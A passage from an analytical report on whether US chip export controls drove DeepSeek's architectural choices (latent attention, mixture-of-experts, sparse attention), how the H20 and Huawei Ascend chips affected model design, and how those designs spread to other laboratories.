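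Unlike these methods, MLA compresses keys and values into one short vector. But it appeared in May 2024, around the same time as several other attempts to shrink the cache. *MLKV* (2024), posted in June, shares keys and values between layers as well as between heads. It cites *You Only Cache Once*, a May paper by researchers at Microsoft and Tsinghua University, in which the upper half of a model reuses a single cache that the lower half produces. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash of September 2026 has much the same arrangement.

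Sparse attention predates the controls. OpenAI described a sparse transformer in 2019, and Google researchers followed with Big Bird in 2020. These models read earlier tokens in largely fixed patterns, such as the nearest neighbours plus a few tokens picked at random. DeepSeek's indexer selects tokens by their content, which is more useful because the important passage may be anywhere in the text. Google's Reformer, also from 2020, already selected by content, by grouping similar vectors. DeepSeek added a selection method that takes little compute and works in a leading model with very long texts.

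Precedents are only limited evidence that the same designs would have appeared without the controls. Researchers publish many ideas that no company builds into a large model, and a chip shortage could determine which ones a company takes up. The reasons DeepSeek gave for its choices are therefore important.

### What DeepSeek's founder said about his motives

Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, gave an interview to a Chinese business publication in July 2024, before his company was famous. ChinaTalk's *Deepseek* is an annotated translation of the interview. When asked whether he planned to raise capital, Liang said that DeepSeek had never been short of money and that its real problem was the "bans on shipments of advanced chips". This is good evidence that the controls hurt DeepSeek, but Liang was not explaining where its designs came from.

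The interviewer asked Liang why DeepSeek had not copied the architecture of Meta's Llama, as most Chinese companies did. Liang said that using Llama's architecture was reasonable for a company that only wanted to build applications. But DeepSeek wanted to build artificial general intelligence, he said, which required new model structures that could achieve more "with limited resources". The phrase could refer to a shortage caused by the controls, but Alibaba's researchers had used the same words in 2021, before the controls.

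The interviewer's remark about Llama counts against the claim. The controls applied to every Chinese laboratory, yet most were still using an American dense architecture in 2024. If a chip shortage were enough to produce new designs, more of those laboratories should have produced them, so DeepSeek must at least have had something else that the others lacked.

Liang said that MLA began with a young researcher who summarized the main trends in how attention mechanisms were developing and then thought of designing an alternative. DeepSeek formed a team, which took months to make the idea work. According to ChinaTalk's translation, anyone at the company could use the training cluster without approval, and management assigned more resources once an idea looked promising. A company desperately short of chips could hardly have allowed such open access. Liang did not mention the controls in connection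 with MLA.

The interview is limited evidence, because Liang had reasons to present his company as creative, and a researcher who follows a personal interest may still choose a problem because the people around him worry about the cost of compute. But Liang complained about the chip bans elsewhere in the interview, so he was evidently not avoiding the subject.

CSIS draws a stronger link from another remark it attributes to Liang, that Chinese companies need two to four times as much computing power for the same results. It interprets this as the effect of using H800s instead of H100s. In the July 2024 interview, Liang explains a similar figure differently. He estimates that the best Chinese laboratories were behind by a factor of two in model structure and training methods, and by another factor of two in how well they used data, which makes a factor of four in total. On this account, they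 needed the extra computing power because their methods were inferior, and DeepSeek could reduce that need by improving its designs, whichever chips it used.

### The hedge fund and the price war

DeepSeek's interest in efficiency also comes partly from High-Flyer, the hedge fund that owns it. High-frequency traders compete to react first to market news, so they spend heavily on faster computers and networks. CSIS reports that High-Flyer had about 100 AI chips in 2015, 1,000 in 2019 and more than 10,000 by mid-2022, when only four other Chinese companies had as many. It concludes that the fund was obsessed with computing efficiency before the controls, although mainly with reducing delays. High-Flyer's 2021 cluster, which used slower links to save about half the usual cost, is consistent with this early interest in efficiency.

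The price war among Chinese AI companies came too late to explain the designs. DeepSeek released V2, the first model with MLA, in May 2024 and charged 1 yuan per million tokens, about a seventh of the price of Llama 3 70B and a seventieth that of GPT-4 Turbo. ByteDance cut the price of its main model to match, and Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent also lowered their prices. Liang told his interviewer that DeepSeek had not planned to start a price war. He said its costs had fallen while it explored new architectures, and it set its price slightly above them.

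After May 2024, the price war gave every Chinese company a commercial reason to adopt cheaper designs, and this reason would have existed even with unlimited chips. Later Chinese models are therefore weaker evidence for the effect of the controls than DeepSeek's early ones. Brookings, an American research institute, attributes the Chinese focus on efficiency to several causes, including limited access to compute, limited capital and the government's policy priorities.

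### Rich and poor laboratories

Lin Junyang, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, provided the best support from inside a Chinese laboratory for the claim that the controls caused these designs. At a conference in Beijing in January 2026, he distinguished the innovation of rich people from that of poor people (transcript in Geopolitechs' *A Conversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models*). He said that rich laboratories can waste chips and do not always have an incentive to optimize their algorithms and infrastructure closely, as poor ones must. He estimated that the US had 10 to 100 times as much compute as China.

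Lin is well placed to judge because he was one of the main developers of Alibaba's trillion-parameter models in 2021. But that work also complicates his point, since his team was already getting the most out of a few hundred older chips when Alibaba could legally buy newer ones. The controls may have made such efficiency more important, but they did not start it in his case.

He also described an opposing effect, in which scarce compute limits research. OpenAI and its competitors, he said, devote huge amounts of compute to research on next-generation models, while Chinese companies use most of theirs to deliver current products. New architectures require many experiments, most of which fail. A chip shortage therefore makes a more efficient design more valuable but harder to find, and it is not obvious which effect is larger.

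At the same event, Yao Shunyu, who had moved from OpenAI to the Chinese company Tencent, said Chinese teams were excellent at doing more with fewer chips within an existing framework, but that too few people were willing to try completely new approaches. If he is right, a shortage of chips should lead to better versions of known designs. This describes DeepSeek's MoE fairly well, but MLA less well.

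Tang Jie, the Tsinghua professor who led the Wu Dao project, argued that additional scale was bringing smaller and smaller gains, and asked whether an improvement was worth another one or two billion dollars. This reason for efficiency has little to do with chip scarcity, and it also applies to American companies that can get all the chips they want.

### Was V3 on the trend line?

Another argument is based on how fast costs were falling anyway, rather than on motives. Its best-known version is in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, a January 2025 essay that Dario Amodei wrote to defend stricter chip controls. Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, an American competitor of DeepSeek. He praises DeepSeek's improvements to the KV cache and to mixture-of-experts, but says the controls were "not the main factor" behind its innovation.

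His calculation starts from the observation that developers keep finding ways to reach a given level of performance with less compute. If the cost falls by a factor r each year, then after t years it is

C × r^(−t),

where C is the original cost. Amodei guesses that r is about 4. Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet 9 to 12 months before he wrote the essay, so he would expect a model of the same quality to cost 3 to 4 times less by January 2025. He judges V3 to be somewhat worse than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4o, by an amount equal to another factor of two in training compute. A laboratory on the trend line should therefore have been able to train V3 for about an eighth of what the American models cost.

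DeepSeek put the cost of V3's training run at $5.6 million, and Amodei says Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars. If Sonnet cost between $30 million and $50 million, it cost about 5.4 to 9 times as much as V3. That would put V3 close to the trend line, as Amodei says.

The result depends on the assumed rate, which Amodei does not derive from data. In a 2020 paper, his own team found a factor of 1.68 a year, which he believes has since increased. Epoch AI, a research institute that CSIS cites, estimates a factor of 3. Over a full year, with the factor of two for quality, these rates imply savings of 3.4 and 6 times, compared with 8 times at Amodei's rate. V3 is clearly ahead of the trend at the lowest rate and roughly on it at the other two.

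Prices for using models have fallen much faster. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) repeats a figure from Stanford University's AI Index that running a model as good as GPT-3.5 became more than 280 times cheaper in the 23 months to October 2024, a factor of about 19 a year. The figure also reflects better chips, smaller models and competition between sellers, so it can't replace the estimates for training. But it shows that costs were falling rapidly before V3 existed, and the cheap model at the end of the comparison came from Google.

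The choice of comparison matters as much as the rate. Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, then the best open-weight model from an American company, in July 2024, five months before V3. Training it took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, ten times as many as the roughly 3.7 × 10²⁴ for V3. Even at Amodei's rate, a tenfold reduction in computation should take about 20 months, so V3 was far ahead of the trend by this comparison.

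Much of that gap probably reflects Meta's choice of a dense architecture. Liang said in 2024 that Llama's structure was about two generations behind the best international work in training efficiency and inference cost. CSIS reports that American companies had already discovered some of DeepSeek's techniques and kept them secret, while others were new. Outsiders could see Llama's design but not those of the leading closed models, so V3 looked like a bigger leap than it was.

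### A trend does not choose a design

Even if V3 was exactly on the trend line, that would not show whether the controls affected its design. The trend results from work at many laboratories on training methods, data and architecture. It can be used to predict that the cost of a given level of performance will fall, but not who will reduce it or by which method. CSIS compares this to computer chips, whose performance improved at a predictable rate for decades, though nobody could have predicted which companies would be responsible.

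If the controls led Chinese researchers to work on attention instead of data, DeepSeek might have invented MLA because of the controls, even though the overall rate of progress hardly changed. Amodei's calculation makes it likely that somebody would soon have trained a model as cheap as V3, but it is much weaker evidence that the model would have been Chinese or used MLA.

Amodei's statement about the main factor also assumes that DeepSeek was not much shorter of chips than American companies. He bases this on reports that it had 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips. SemiAnalysis, the source of that estimate, thought that about 10,000 were H800s and another 10,000 were H100s. But DeepSeek's engineers wrote that policy had limited the cluster they built to about 2,000 H800s. The accounts may both be right, since a company can have many chips but be able to connect only a few of them for one training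 run. However, the higher estimate relies on information from outside the company, and Amodei said he could not be certain of it.

When DeepSeek was developing its version of MoE in 2023, the shortage was also less severe than it later became. Chinese companies could legally buy H800s, which had the H100's full computing speed, until the United States tightened the rules that October. DeepSeek may have expected stricter rules while it worked on the design, which it first described in a paper in January 2024.

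### Forks and research papers

Jin and colleagues looked for the effect of American policy in large datasets. Their first measure is the number of forks on GitHub, a website where developers share software. A fork is a developer's own copy of a project, usually made to use or change it. The researchers counted each project's weekly forks around four events: the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022, the chip rules of October 2022 and October 2023, and the rule of December 2024.

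Forks of projects related to language models rose by an average of 0.143 per project per week among developers classified as Chinese, or one additional fork per project every seven weeks, and by 0.012 among those classified as American. The difference-in-differences method uses the American increase to estimate what would have happened in China without the policy, and subtracting it leaves 0.131. A second step subtracts the same comparison for projects unrelated to language models, to remove general changes in Chinese activity on GitHub.

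The classification by country is crude. Jin and colleagues had no record of where the developers lived, so they used the time of day and counted every fork made before 18:00 as Chinese. If they used Coordinated Universal Time, as GitHub's public records do, the Chinese group covers 18 hours, including the working day in Europe and India and the morning on the American east coast. A worldwide increase spread evenly over the day would add three times as many forks to the Chinese group as to the American one. The measured ratio is about twelve to one, so such an increase alone doesn't explain the result, but some of the increase counted as Chinese may have happened elsewhere.

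The dates cause further difficulties. The CHIPS Act mainly subsidized American chip factories and did not stop China from buying AI chips. The baseline is the week before each event, which for the rule of 7 October 2022 overlapped China's National Day holiday (1 to 7 October), so Chinese activity may have been unusually low. The comparison with other projects should remove part of this effect, but the two headline figures do not include that comparison. DeepSeek released V3 on 26 December 2024, less than four weeks after the December rule and within the study's five-week window. The release gave developers a strong reason to copy language-model software that month, regardless of American policy.

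For the second measure, Jin and colleagues searched the titles and summaries of AI papers from 2022 to 2025 for terms connected with saving resources. They sorted the papers into six topics, such as compression, memory use and running models on small devices. For each topic and quarter q they calculated

(China(q) − US(q)) − (China(0) − US(0)),

where China(q) and US(q) are the numbers of contributions by authors in each country, and 0 stands for the third quarter of 2022, just before the first controls. The result rose after the controls, which they describe as a relative shift of Chinese research toward efficiency.

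This measure can rise without any such shift because it counts contributions rather than shares. Suppose Chinese authors made 100 contributions on compression in the baseline quarter and American authors made 80. If both numbers later double, the gap grows from 20 to 40 and the measure rises by 20, even if compression makes up the same share of each country's research as before. The same study shows that Chinese AI research grew quickly in this period. The data also include only two quarters before the baseline, too few to tell whether the gap was already widening.

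The measure's list of terms limits what it can show about DeepSeek's designs. The list includes "KV cache", "pruning", "distillation" and many others, but not mixture-of-experts or sparse attention. A paper on either design counts only if it also uses one of the listed terms.

Jin and colleagues write only that the controls are "associated" with these changes. They also cite a 2024 study in *Management Science* by Han, Jiang and Mei as evidence that American restrictions encouraged Chinese companies to develop domestic substitutes. Substitution is a different kind of response, since a company can replace a foreign supplier without changing its model's architecture. A better test of the causal claim would compare Chinese models with those of equally well-funded laboratories that could buy any chip. Mistral, one such laboratory, also chose a mixture-of-experts design.

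### How the answer differs by design

Mixture-of-experts would almost certainly have become common in China without the controls. Alibaba and Tsinghua had built such models with more than a trillion parameters by 2021, and OpenAI and Mistral returned to the design at about the same time as DeepSeek. The controls may still have affected how small a share of its parameters DeepSeek's model uses for each token. V3 uses about 6 per cent, while Mixtral uses more than a quarter, and a company that can't buy more chips has a strong reason to lower that share. But Google, which faced no such restriction, used an even smaller share in its 2017 experiments, so V3's low share is weak evidence at most that the controls affected the design.

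The case that the controls produced MLA is weaker. MLA saves memory, which the rules did not restrict when DeepSeek developed the design, and Liang traces it to one researcher's interest in how attention was changing. Its exact form was less predictable than the spread of MoE. If that researcher had worked on something else, DeepSeek might well have used grouped-query attention or shared its cache between layers, with or without the controls.

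Sparse attention is the hardest of the three to judge because the best evidence of DeepSeek's motives is older than the design. DeepSeek first used it in a main model in late 2025, more than a year after Liang's interview and after several further rounds of restrictions. By then the company had many more users to serve with a limited supply of chips, so a method that reduced both calculation and memory traffic would have been especially valuable. But processing long texts efficiently had been a problem for OpenAI and Google since at least 2019, and the spread of AI agents made it worse for everyone. The controls plausibly led DeepSeek to adopt sparse attention sooner, but it would probably have done so eventually without them.

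## How did the H20 and Huawei's Ascend chips change model design?

The H800 differs from the H100 only in its links to other chips, so it is a narrow test of how hardware limits affect model design. The H20 and Huawei's Ascend chips are a better test because they have a different balance of computing power and memory. If hardware limits drive design, labs that depend on these chips should build models that differ from DeepSeek-V3.

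### The H20 reads quickly and calculates slowly

The H20's fast memory and low computing power show most clearly in the number of operations it can perform in the time it takes to read one byte. With 8-bit numbers, this ratio is

1,979 trillion / 3.35 trillion = 591 for the H800, and

296 trillion / 4.0 trillion = 74 for the H20.

Attention runs most efficiently when its arithmetic intensity is close to the chip's ratio of computing power to memory bandwidth. If the intensity is much higher, the memory sits idle while the chip calculates. Multi-head latent attention (MLA) has a very high intensity because all the heads in a layer share one stored vector.

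When V3 generates a token after 32,000 tokens of text, with its KV cache in 8-bit form, attention reads about 1.15 gigabytes and performs about 590 billion operations. At peak speed, an H800 needs 0.34 milliseconds to read the data and 0.30 to do the calculations, so the two are nearly balanced. An H20 needs 0.29 milliseconds to read the data but 2.0 to do the calculations.

### Step-3: attention for weaker chips

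*Step-3 is Large yet Affordable* (2025), a paper by the Chinese start-up StepFun, bases its main argument on this mismatch. StepFun says some developers shrink the KV cache in ways that require too much computation, which makes their models expensive to run on "more affordable but weaker hardware". It designed Step-3, which has 321 billion parameters, 38 billion of them active, to generate text cheaply on the H800, H20, A800 and Ascend 910B (the predecessor of the 910C).

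Step-3 uses multi-matrix factorization attention (MFA), which StepFun had introduced in late 2024. Each layer has 64 heads that share one key and one value of 256 numbers each, a form of multi-query attention with larger heads. To save parameters, the model computes the queries in two steps, shrinking the token's vector to 2,048 numbers and then expanding it to 64 × 256 = 16,384. Each layer stores 512 numbers per token, slightly fewer than V3's 576. Each head uses every stored number in one multiplication and one addition, so the intensity is 64 × 2 = 128 operations per byte.

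StepFun gives MLA an intensity of 512 by the same method. The exact figure is about 484, because V3's 64 position numbers are used to compute the scores but not to sum the values. The difference is too small to affect the argument.

The table shows StepFun's results for attention over texts of 32,000 tokens. The costs are estimates in dollars per million generated tokens, assuming that the chips run at peak speed and rent for $2.00 an hour (H800), $0.80 (H20) and $0.67 (910B, an estimated price). The times are measurements in microseconds for one layer, with four chips serving 256 texts at once.

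| Model and attention method | Operations per byte | Cost, H800 | Cost, H20 | Cost, 910B | Time, H800 | Time, H20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, MLA | 512 | 0.197 | 0.460 | 0.407 | 1,125 | 4,817 |
| Qwen3 235B, grouped-query | 32 | 0.527 | 0.185 | 0.376 | 1,391 | 3,042 |
| Step-3, MFA | 128 | 0.176 | 0.114 | 0.133 | 791 | 1,452 |

The measurements support StepFun's claim about MLA, which is faster than grouped-query attention on the H800 but much slower on the H20. The calculation alone would take an H20 about 3,900 of the 4,817 microseconds, so the chip's low computing speed explains most of the delay.

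Grouped-query attention fits the theory less well. It took more than twice as long on the H20 as on the H800, though it should have been faster because it depends on memory bandwidth and the H20 has more. The H20 also took nearly three times as long as reading the cache requires. At StepFun's rental prices, the measured times imply that moving Qwen3's attention from H800s to H20s would save about 13 per cent, while the estimates imply 65 per cent. The ratio of calculation to bandwidth clearly matters, but it isn't enough to predict how a design will perform on a chip.

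MFA was the fastest method on both chips, so even a company with plenty of H100s would have had a reason to choose it, although its advantage over MLA is much larger on the H20. StepFun's paper compares costs but not the quality of the models' answers, so it doesn't show whether MFA makes the answers worse.

### Which chip do V3's experts suit?

StepFun also runs attention on one group of chips and the experts on another, an unusual setup that lets each part use the hardware that suits it. StepFun estimates that Step-3 is cheapest to run with attention on H20s and the experts on H800s. With texts of 8,000 tokens, this would cost $0.055 per million tokens, compared with $0.068 for V3 on H800s alone.

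This arrangement limits how few experts a token can use. Each byte of an expert's parameters supports two operations per token, so a chip with a ratio of r needs r/2 tokens per expert to stay busy. If each token uses a share S of the experts, the whole batch must contain r/(2S) tokens. The network carries three bytes for each of the H numbers in a token's vector. To give each user 20 tokens per second, StepFun allows 16.6 milliseconds for communication across all L layers. The smallest efficient share is then

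S = 3 × H × L × r / (2 × network speed × 16.6 milliseconds).

For a model with V3's 61 layers and vectors of 7,168 numbers, this gives 0.058 on the H800, 0.034 on the 910B and only 0.007 on the H20. V3 uses 9 of 257 experts, a share of 0.035. By this measure, V3's attention suits the H800, but its experts suit the H20 or the Ascend 910B better. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that DeepSeek fitted the whole model to the H800. DeepSeek can partly avoid the mismatch by spreading the experts over hundreds of chips, which reduces the traffic to each server.

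StepFun designed Step-3 to use about 8% of its experts for each token, so that the experts would run well on H800s. In StepFun's tests on Nvidia chips of the H100's generation, Step-3 generated 4,039 tokens per second per chip, compared with a published peak of 2,324 for DeepSeek's V3. Much of this lead comes from Step-3's smaller size and lower-precision attention. StepFun estimates that a version with about 600 billion parameters and attention at V3's precision would generate 2,880.

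Step-3 is the clearest case of available chips affecting a model's architecture, but StepFun changed only some parts. It kept the same number of layers and vector length as DeepSeek-V3 and borrowed DeepSeek's shared-expert design.

### Tencent trains on the H20

The H20 is much worse for training than for generating text, but Tencent used H20s to train Hunyuan-Large, a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model it released in November 2024, according to the model's documentation. *Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024) examined the model's code and concluded that better software had undermined controls based on hardware thresholds.

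They credit MoE, 16-bit numbers, fast communication between chips and DeepSpeed, a Microsoft library that divides a model's training data structures among many chips. None of these is specific to the H20. They call the 16-bit format the de facto standard, and American universities with too few chips use similar methods.

Gupta and his co-authors trace only one effect to the H20, a change in the training procedure. Developers whose chips have little memory often process several small batches before each adjustment of the parameters. They say Tencent did not need this technique because the H20 has 96 gigabytes of memory. They also put the H20's performance at three quarters of the H100's, although its calculation speed is only 15 per cent as high. Tencent's Hunyuan-Large is good evidence that a company could train a strong model on H20s, but not that the H20 changed the model's design.

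### Huawei's Pangu models

Huawei has the strongest reason of any developer to fit its models to Ascend, since it makes both. In May 2025 it described two MoE models it had trained on its own chips.

Huawei's smaller model, described in *Pangu Pro MoE* (2025), has 72 billion parameters, 16.5 billion of them active. Its router gives every chip the same amount of work. Ordinary routing can give some chips more work than others, because a token's best experts may be on the same chip. In the paper's example, 24 experts are spread over four chips and each token uses eight. Ordinary routing sends one token to four experts on one chip and none on another, while Huawei's router picks the best two on each chip.

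Huawei measures the problem with an imbalance score,

(largest load on any chip − smallest load on any chip) / number of tokens,

where the load is the number of times a chip has to run an expert. With 64 experts on eight chips, eight experts per token and a batch of 16 tokens, random routing almost always gives a score above zero. Grouped routing always gives exactly zero.

Pangu Pro divides its 64 routed experts into eight equal groups and uses one from each group for every token, along with four shared experts. This allows 8⁸ = 16.8 million combinations, compared with 4.4 billion for an unrestricted choice of eight from 64. A token whose two best experts are in the same group can use only one of them. V3's routing rule also restricts the choice, but it concentrates a token's experts on a few servers instead of spreading them across groups.

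Uneven loads also delay Nvidia chips, so the problem that grouped routing addresses isn't specific to Ascend. Ascend influenced the model's dimensions more directly. Huawei simulated how candidates with different numbers of layers, attention heads and experts would run on two Ascend systems, and chose the one that generated text fastest.

The larger model, with 718 billion parameters, came from a similar search. Huawei's *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) reports simulations of about 10,000 configurations on the Ascend 910B. The eight best all used MLA with 128 heads, one shared expert and eight active routed experts with an inner width of 2,048, as V3 does. One of the eight also had the same number of layers, vector length and number of experts as V3. Huawei chose a configuration that differed from that one only in using vectors of 7,680 numbers instead of 7,168. Longer vectors add more calculation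 than memory traffic, which suits Ascend because its computing speed is high relative to its bandwidth.

Huawei had already settled on a model of about 700 billion parameters and included MLA settings among the search options, so a result close to V3 is less surprising. The same result from a fully open search would be strong evidence that very different chips suit nearly the same model.

Huawei says MLA suits Ascend better than grouped-query attention does, which seems to contradict StepFun. Which one costs less depends largely on whether the model stores its cache in 8 or 16 bits. With an 8-bit cache and texts of 8,000 tokens, StepFun estimates that attention on the 910B costs $0.113 for V3, which uses MLA, and $0.101 for Qwen3, which uses grouped-query attention. A 16-bit cache doubles the data to read. By the same formula, this raises Qwen3's cost to about $0.19 but leaves V3's at $0.113,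 because computation is still V3's bottleneck.

Pangu Pro, however, uses grouped-query attention. StepFun estimates that generating text on the 910B costs more with Pangu Pro than with Step-3 ($0.114 against $0.078 per million tokens), although Pangu Pro has less than half as many active parameters. StepFun acknowledges that Huawei was mainly concerned with training, and estimates that Pangu Pro is more than 50 per cent cheaper to train. Within one month, Huawei had described models with different attention methods and routing rules for the same family of chips, so it still had a good deal of freedom in designing models for this hardware.

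Huawei put much of its effort into software. It reorganized communication and memory use, which raised the share of the chips' peak speed used in training the larger model from 18.9 to 30 per cent. About 6,000 Ascend chips then processed 1.46 million tokens per second. At that rate, V3's 14.8 trillion training tokens would take 117 days, compared with 54 days on 2,048 H800s.

### DeepSeek prepares for Chinese chips

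DeepSeek made its first public change for Chinese chips in August 2025, with V3.1. It adopted a new format, called UE8M0, for the scaling factors that keep 8-bit numbers within range. In this format, each factor must be a power of two. For a group whose largest number is 100, the ideal factor would be 4.48, but the format uses 4. A chip can multiply by 4 just by changing a number's exponent, which requires simpler circuits than multiplying by 4.48.

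DeepSeek wrote on the Chinese social network WeChat that the format was for "soon-to-be-released next-generation domestic chips" (Fortune, 2025), and shares in Chinese chip companies jumped. Most Chinese chips at the time supported only 16-bit numbers natively, according to Geopolitechs' *A Single Sentence From DeepSeek Sends Chinese Chip Stocks Soaring*.

DeepSeek gave a broader reason on the model's download page, saying the format ensured compatibility with microscaling, which gives small groups of numbers their own scaling factors. Wallstreetcn's *What is the UE8M0 FP8 that ignites domestic computing power chips?* (2025) notes that microscaling is an industry standard from 2023 and that Nvidia's Blackwell chips support it too. The change prepared V3.1 for Chinese hardware without moving it away from Nvidia's or altering its architecture.

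Training on Ascend proved harder. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing three people, that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to use Huawei's chips and that persistent technical problems had disrupted the training of its next model, R2. According to the report, as quoted in insideHPC's *DeepSeek Model Delay Forces Use of NVIDIA GPUs* (2025), DeepSeek went back to Nvidia for training and kept Ascend for inference. The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly delayed its latest AI model after technical issues* adds that Huawei engineers worked on site but did not achieve a successful training run. Both articles rely on the Financial Times, so they don't confirm each other.

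If the report is right, DeepSeek responded to the problem by switching chips rather than redesigning the model. The architecture was probably not the obstacle, since Huawei had trained a model with almost the same architecture on Ascend a few months earlier.

DeepSeek's software for V4 lets chips calculate and communicate at the same time, and the company tested it on both Nvidia and Ascend chips. *DeepSeek-V4* reports a general speedup of 1.5 to 1.73 times, and up to 1.96 times in tasks that require quick responses. DeepSeek at first published only the Nvidia code.

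V4-Pro's experts also suit the newer chips well. At peak speed, an Ascend 910C performs about 1,900 operations in the time its fast link takes to send one byte, and an H20 performs about 660. Both are far below 6,144, the limit for hiding the transfers behind calculation. But *DeepSeek-V4* does not say that DeepSeek chose the experts' width for this reason. It presents the figure as advice to chip makers on how much bandwidth to provide, so the model's design may influence future hardware.

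Huawei and DeepSeek have worked more closely since then. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, report that on 30 September 2026 DeepSeek released Ascend support for six of its software packages, including those for MLA and for communication between experts. They argue that Huawei needs a leading laboratory to prove its chips, and that DeepSeek needs computing power it can't buy elsewhere. In December, DeepSeek published the code it uses to run V4.1-Flash on Ascend chips for customers, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026).

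*DeepSeek V4.1 Pro或为2万亿参数* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), presents V4.1's architecture as designed together with Huawei's chips. V4.1-Flash uses half as many active parameters to read a prompt as to write an answer, and Huawei's Ascend 950 series has separate versions for these two phases. The designs do match, but engineers already separated the phases on Nvidia chips because reading a prompt needs more calculation and writing an answer needs more bandwidth.

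### Training on Ascend in 2026

By 2026, developers had trained models with more than a trillion parameters on Chinese chips, according to the same article, but there was no known confirmed case with two trillion. In June, a Huawei-led team used 1,000 Ascend 910C chips for the post-training of V4-Pro, the stage that turns a base model into a useful assistant. *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model* (James, 2026) attributes the announcement of this work to the Shenzhen government and says the team adjusted all the parameters. The team was adapting an existing model, so its choice of chip had no effect on the architecture.

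How DeepSeek trained V4 is less clear. An email that circulated online congratulates DeepSeek on training V4 on Ascend. 凤凰网's *疑似任正非给梁文锋的邮件曝光* (2026) reproduces the email but says only that it is suspected to be from Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei. Later reports make it unlikely that DeepSeek did all the training on Ascend. In June, Feng (2026), in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance*, still described Chinese chip makers as successful in inference but struggling with training. In November, TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) described training on Ascend as a plan for the next model.

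### Why one design can serve many chips

DeepSeek did not build a separate model for each chip it owned. SemiAnalysis, cited by CSIS, estimated that half of the roughly 60,000 chips that DeepSeek and its parent had in early 2025 were H20s. Multi-head latent attention (MLA) runs slowly on H20s, but DeepSeek kept it in V3.1 and V3.2. Sparse attention, which DeepSeek added in V3.2, reduces the calculation that causes the slowdown. It also reduces computation on other chips when texts are long, so it isn't clear evidence that DeepSeek adapted its design to the H20.

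A developer can also adapt how a model runs without changing the model. Geens and Verhelst note that an operator can switch between recomputing MLA's merged matrix and reading it from memory without changing the trained parameters. Another option is to use more chips. According to Digital Citizen's *DeepSeek CEO Says Huawei’s AI Hardware Can Replace NVIDIA Racks*, DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng told investors that Huawei's latest systems could replace Nvidia's, although they need four processors to match one of Nvidia's.

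Renting chips abroad weakened the pressure further. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in 2026, industry participants described Huawei's chips as about two generations behind. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* concludes that leading Chinese models were still trained largely on Blackwell-class chips that laboratories accessed through partners abroad. A laboratory that trains on rented Blackwells and serves its users at home on H20s or Ascends has a reason to adapt its attention method to the weaker chips, but little reason to change how it trains. Step-3 fits this pattern, since StepFun optimized it for generating text.

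The American rule of November 2026 restricts such rentals, so more training may have to move to Ascend. Epoch AI expects a shortage of high-bandwidth memory to limit Huawei's output until about 2028, when the performance of each chip starts to become the main limit. It projects that Nvidia's advantage in computing speed per gigabyte of memory will grow from nearly 3 times to 9 times between 2026 and 2028. Huawei chips with so little computing speed for their memory would suit models with many parameters but few active at once, and attention methods that do less calculation than MLA for each byte read from memory.

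## How far did these designs spread outside China?

A laboratory can copy DeepSeek's design almost exactly, or it can build its own version of the same idea. Other people only run or study the finished models. These three uses are worth counting separately, because millions of people can download a model without any laboratory changing how it designs its own models.

### Laboratories that copied the design

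Most of the clearest copies are Chinese. The start-up Moonshot AI based its July 2025 model, Kimi K2, on DeepSeek-V3's architecture, according to ByteByteGo's *The Architecture Behind Open-Source LLMs*. Both models use multi-head latent attention (MLA) and one shared expert, but K2 has 384 routed experts to V3's 256, and 64 attention heads per layer to V3's 128. Moonshot calculated that using 128 heads would raise the computation for each new token by 83 per cent with texts of 128,000 tokens, while lowering the prediction error by only 0.5 to 1.2 per cent.

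Zhipu used grouped-query attention in GLM-4.5 in July 2025, then switched to MLA and DeepSeek's sparse attention in GLM-5 seven months later. Huxiu's *中国AI，或许正在重演丰田逆袭底特律的剧本* (2026), a translated account of a visit to 14 Chinese AI organizations, adds that Ant Group's Ling 2.5 also uses MLA and estimates that MLA spread in about a year. That estimate is a little too short, since DeepSeek introduced MLA in May 2024 and the design appeared in K2 14 months later and in GLM-5 after 21 months.

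Moonshot has since taken the experts further than DeepSeek. In Kimi K3, from July 2026, the router chooses 16 of 896 experts, and two shared experts process every token, according to *GC-MoE K3* (2026). The router still uses V3's bias method to balance the load. K3 also shrinks each token's vector from 7,168 numbers to 3,584 before passing it to the routed experts. An expert has three matrices, so it needs

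3 × 3,584 × 3,072 = 33 million parameters

instead of 66 million, and chips can send half as much data to it.

The closest Western copy is Mistral Large 3, a French model from December 2025. Like V3, it compresses keys and values into a 512-number vector and has one shared expert. Mistral halved the number of routed experts to 128, doubled their width and sent each token to four instead of eight, which leaves the amount of calculation unchanged. Mistral could legally buy Nvidia's best chips, and trained the model on 3,000 H200s, but it still chose to use MLA. This fits the earlier finding that MLA makes sense on any chip.

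In India, Sarvam used MLA in its 105-billion-parameter model but grouped-query attention in a smaller one. The South Korean model described in *Motif 3* (2026) predicts extra tokens as V3 does and activates 8 of 384 experts. It combines MLA with differential attention, which subtracts one set of attention weights from another. One layer in four attends to the whole text, while the rest attend only to a window of recent tokens.

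Motif 3 also uses a modified form of manifold-constrained hyper-connections, a newer DeepSeek method. In an ordinary transformer, each layer adds its output to the token's vector. Hyper-connections keep several parallel versions of that vector and use a table of weights to mix them between layers, but *DeepSeek-V4* reports that this often made training unstable in deep models. DeepSeek's method fixes this by requiring that no weight is negative and that each row and column of the table adds up to one. For example, if two versions hold the values 4 and 2, and the table's rows are (0.7, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.7), the new values are 3.4 and 2.6. The total is still 6, so repeated mixing can't make the numbers grow out of control.

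### What the main open-weight models use

The table uses the developers' published figures. The experts column shows how many routed experts process each token and how many a layer contains, excluding shared experts.

| Model | Country | Year | Parameters (billions) | Active share (per cent) | Routed experts | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
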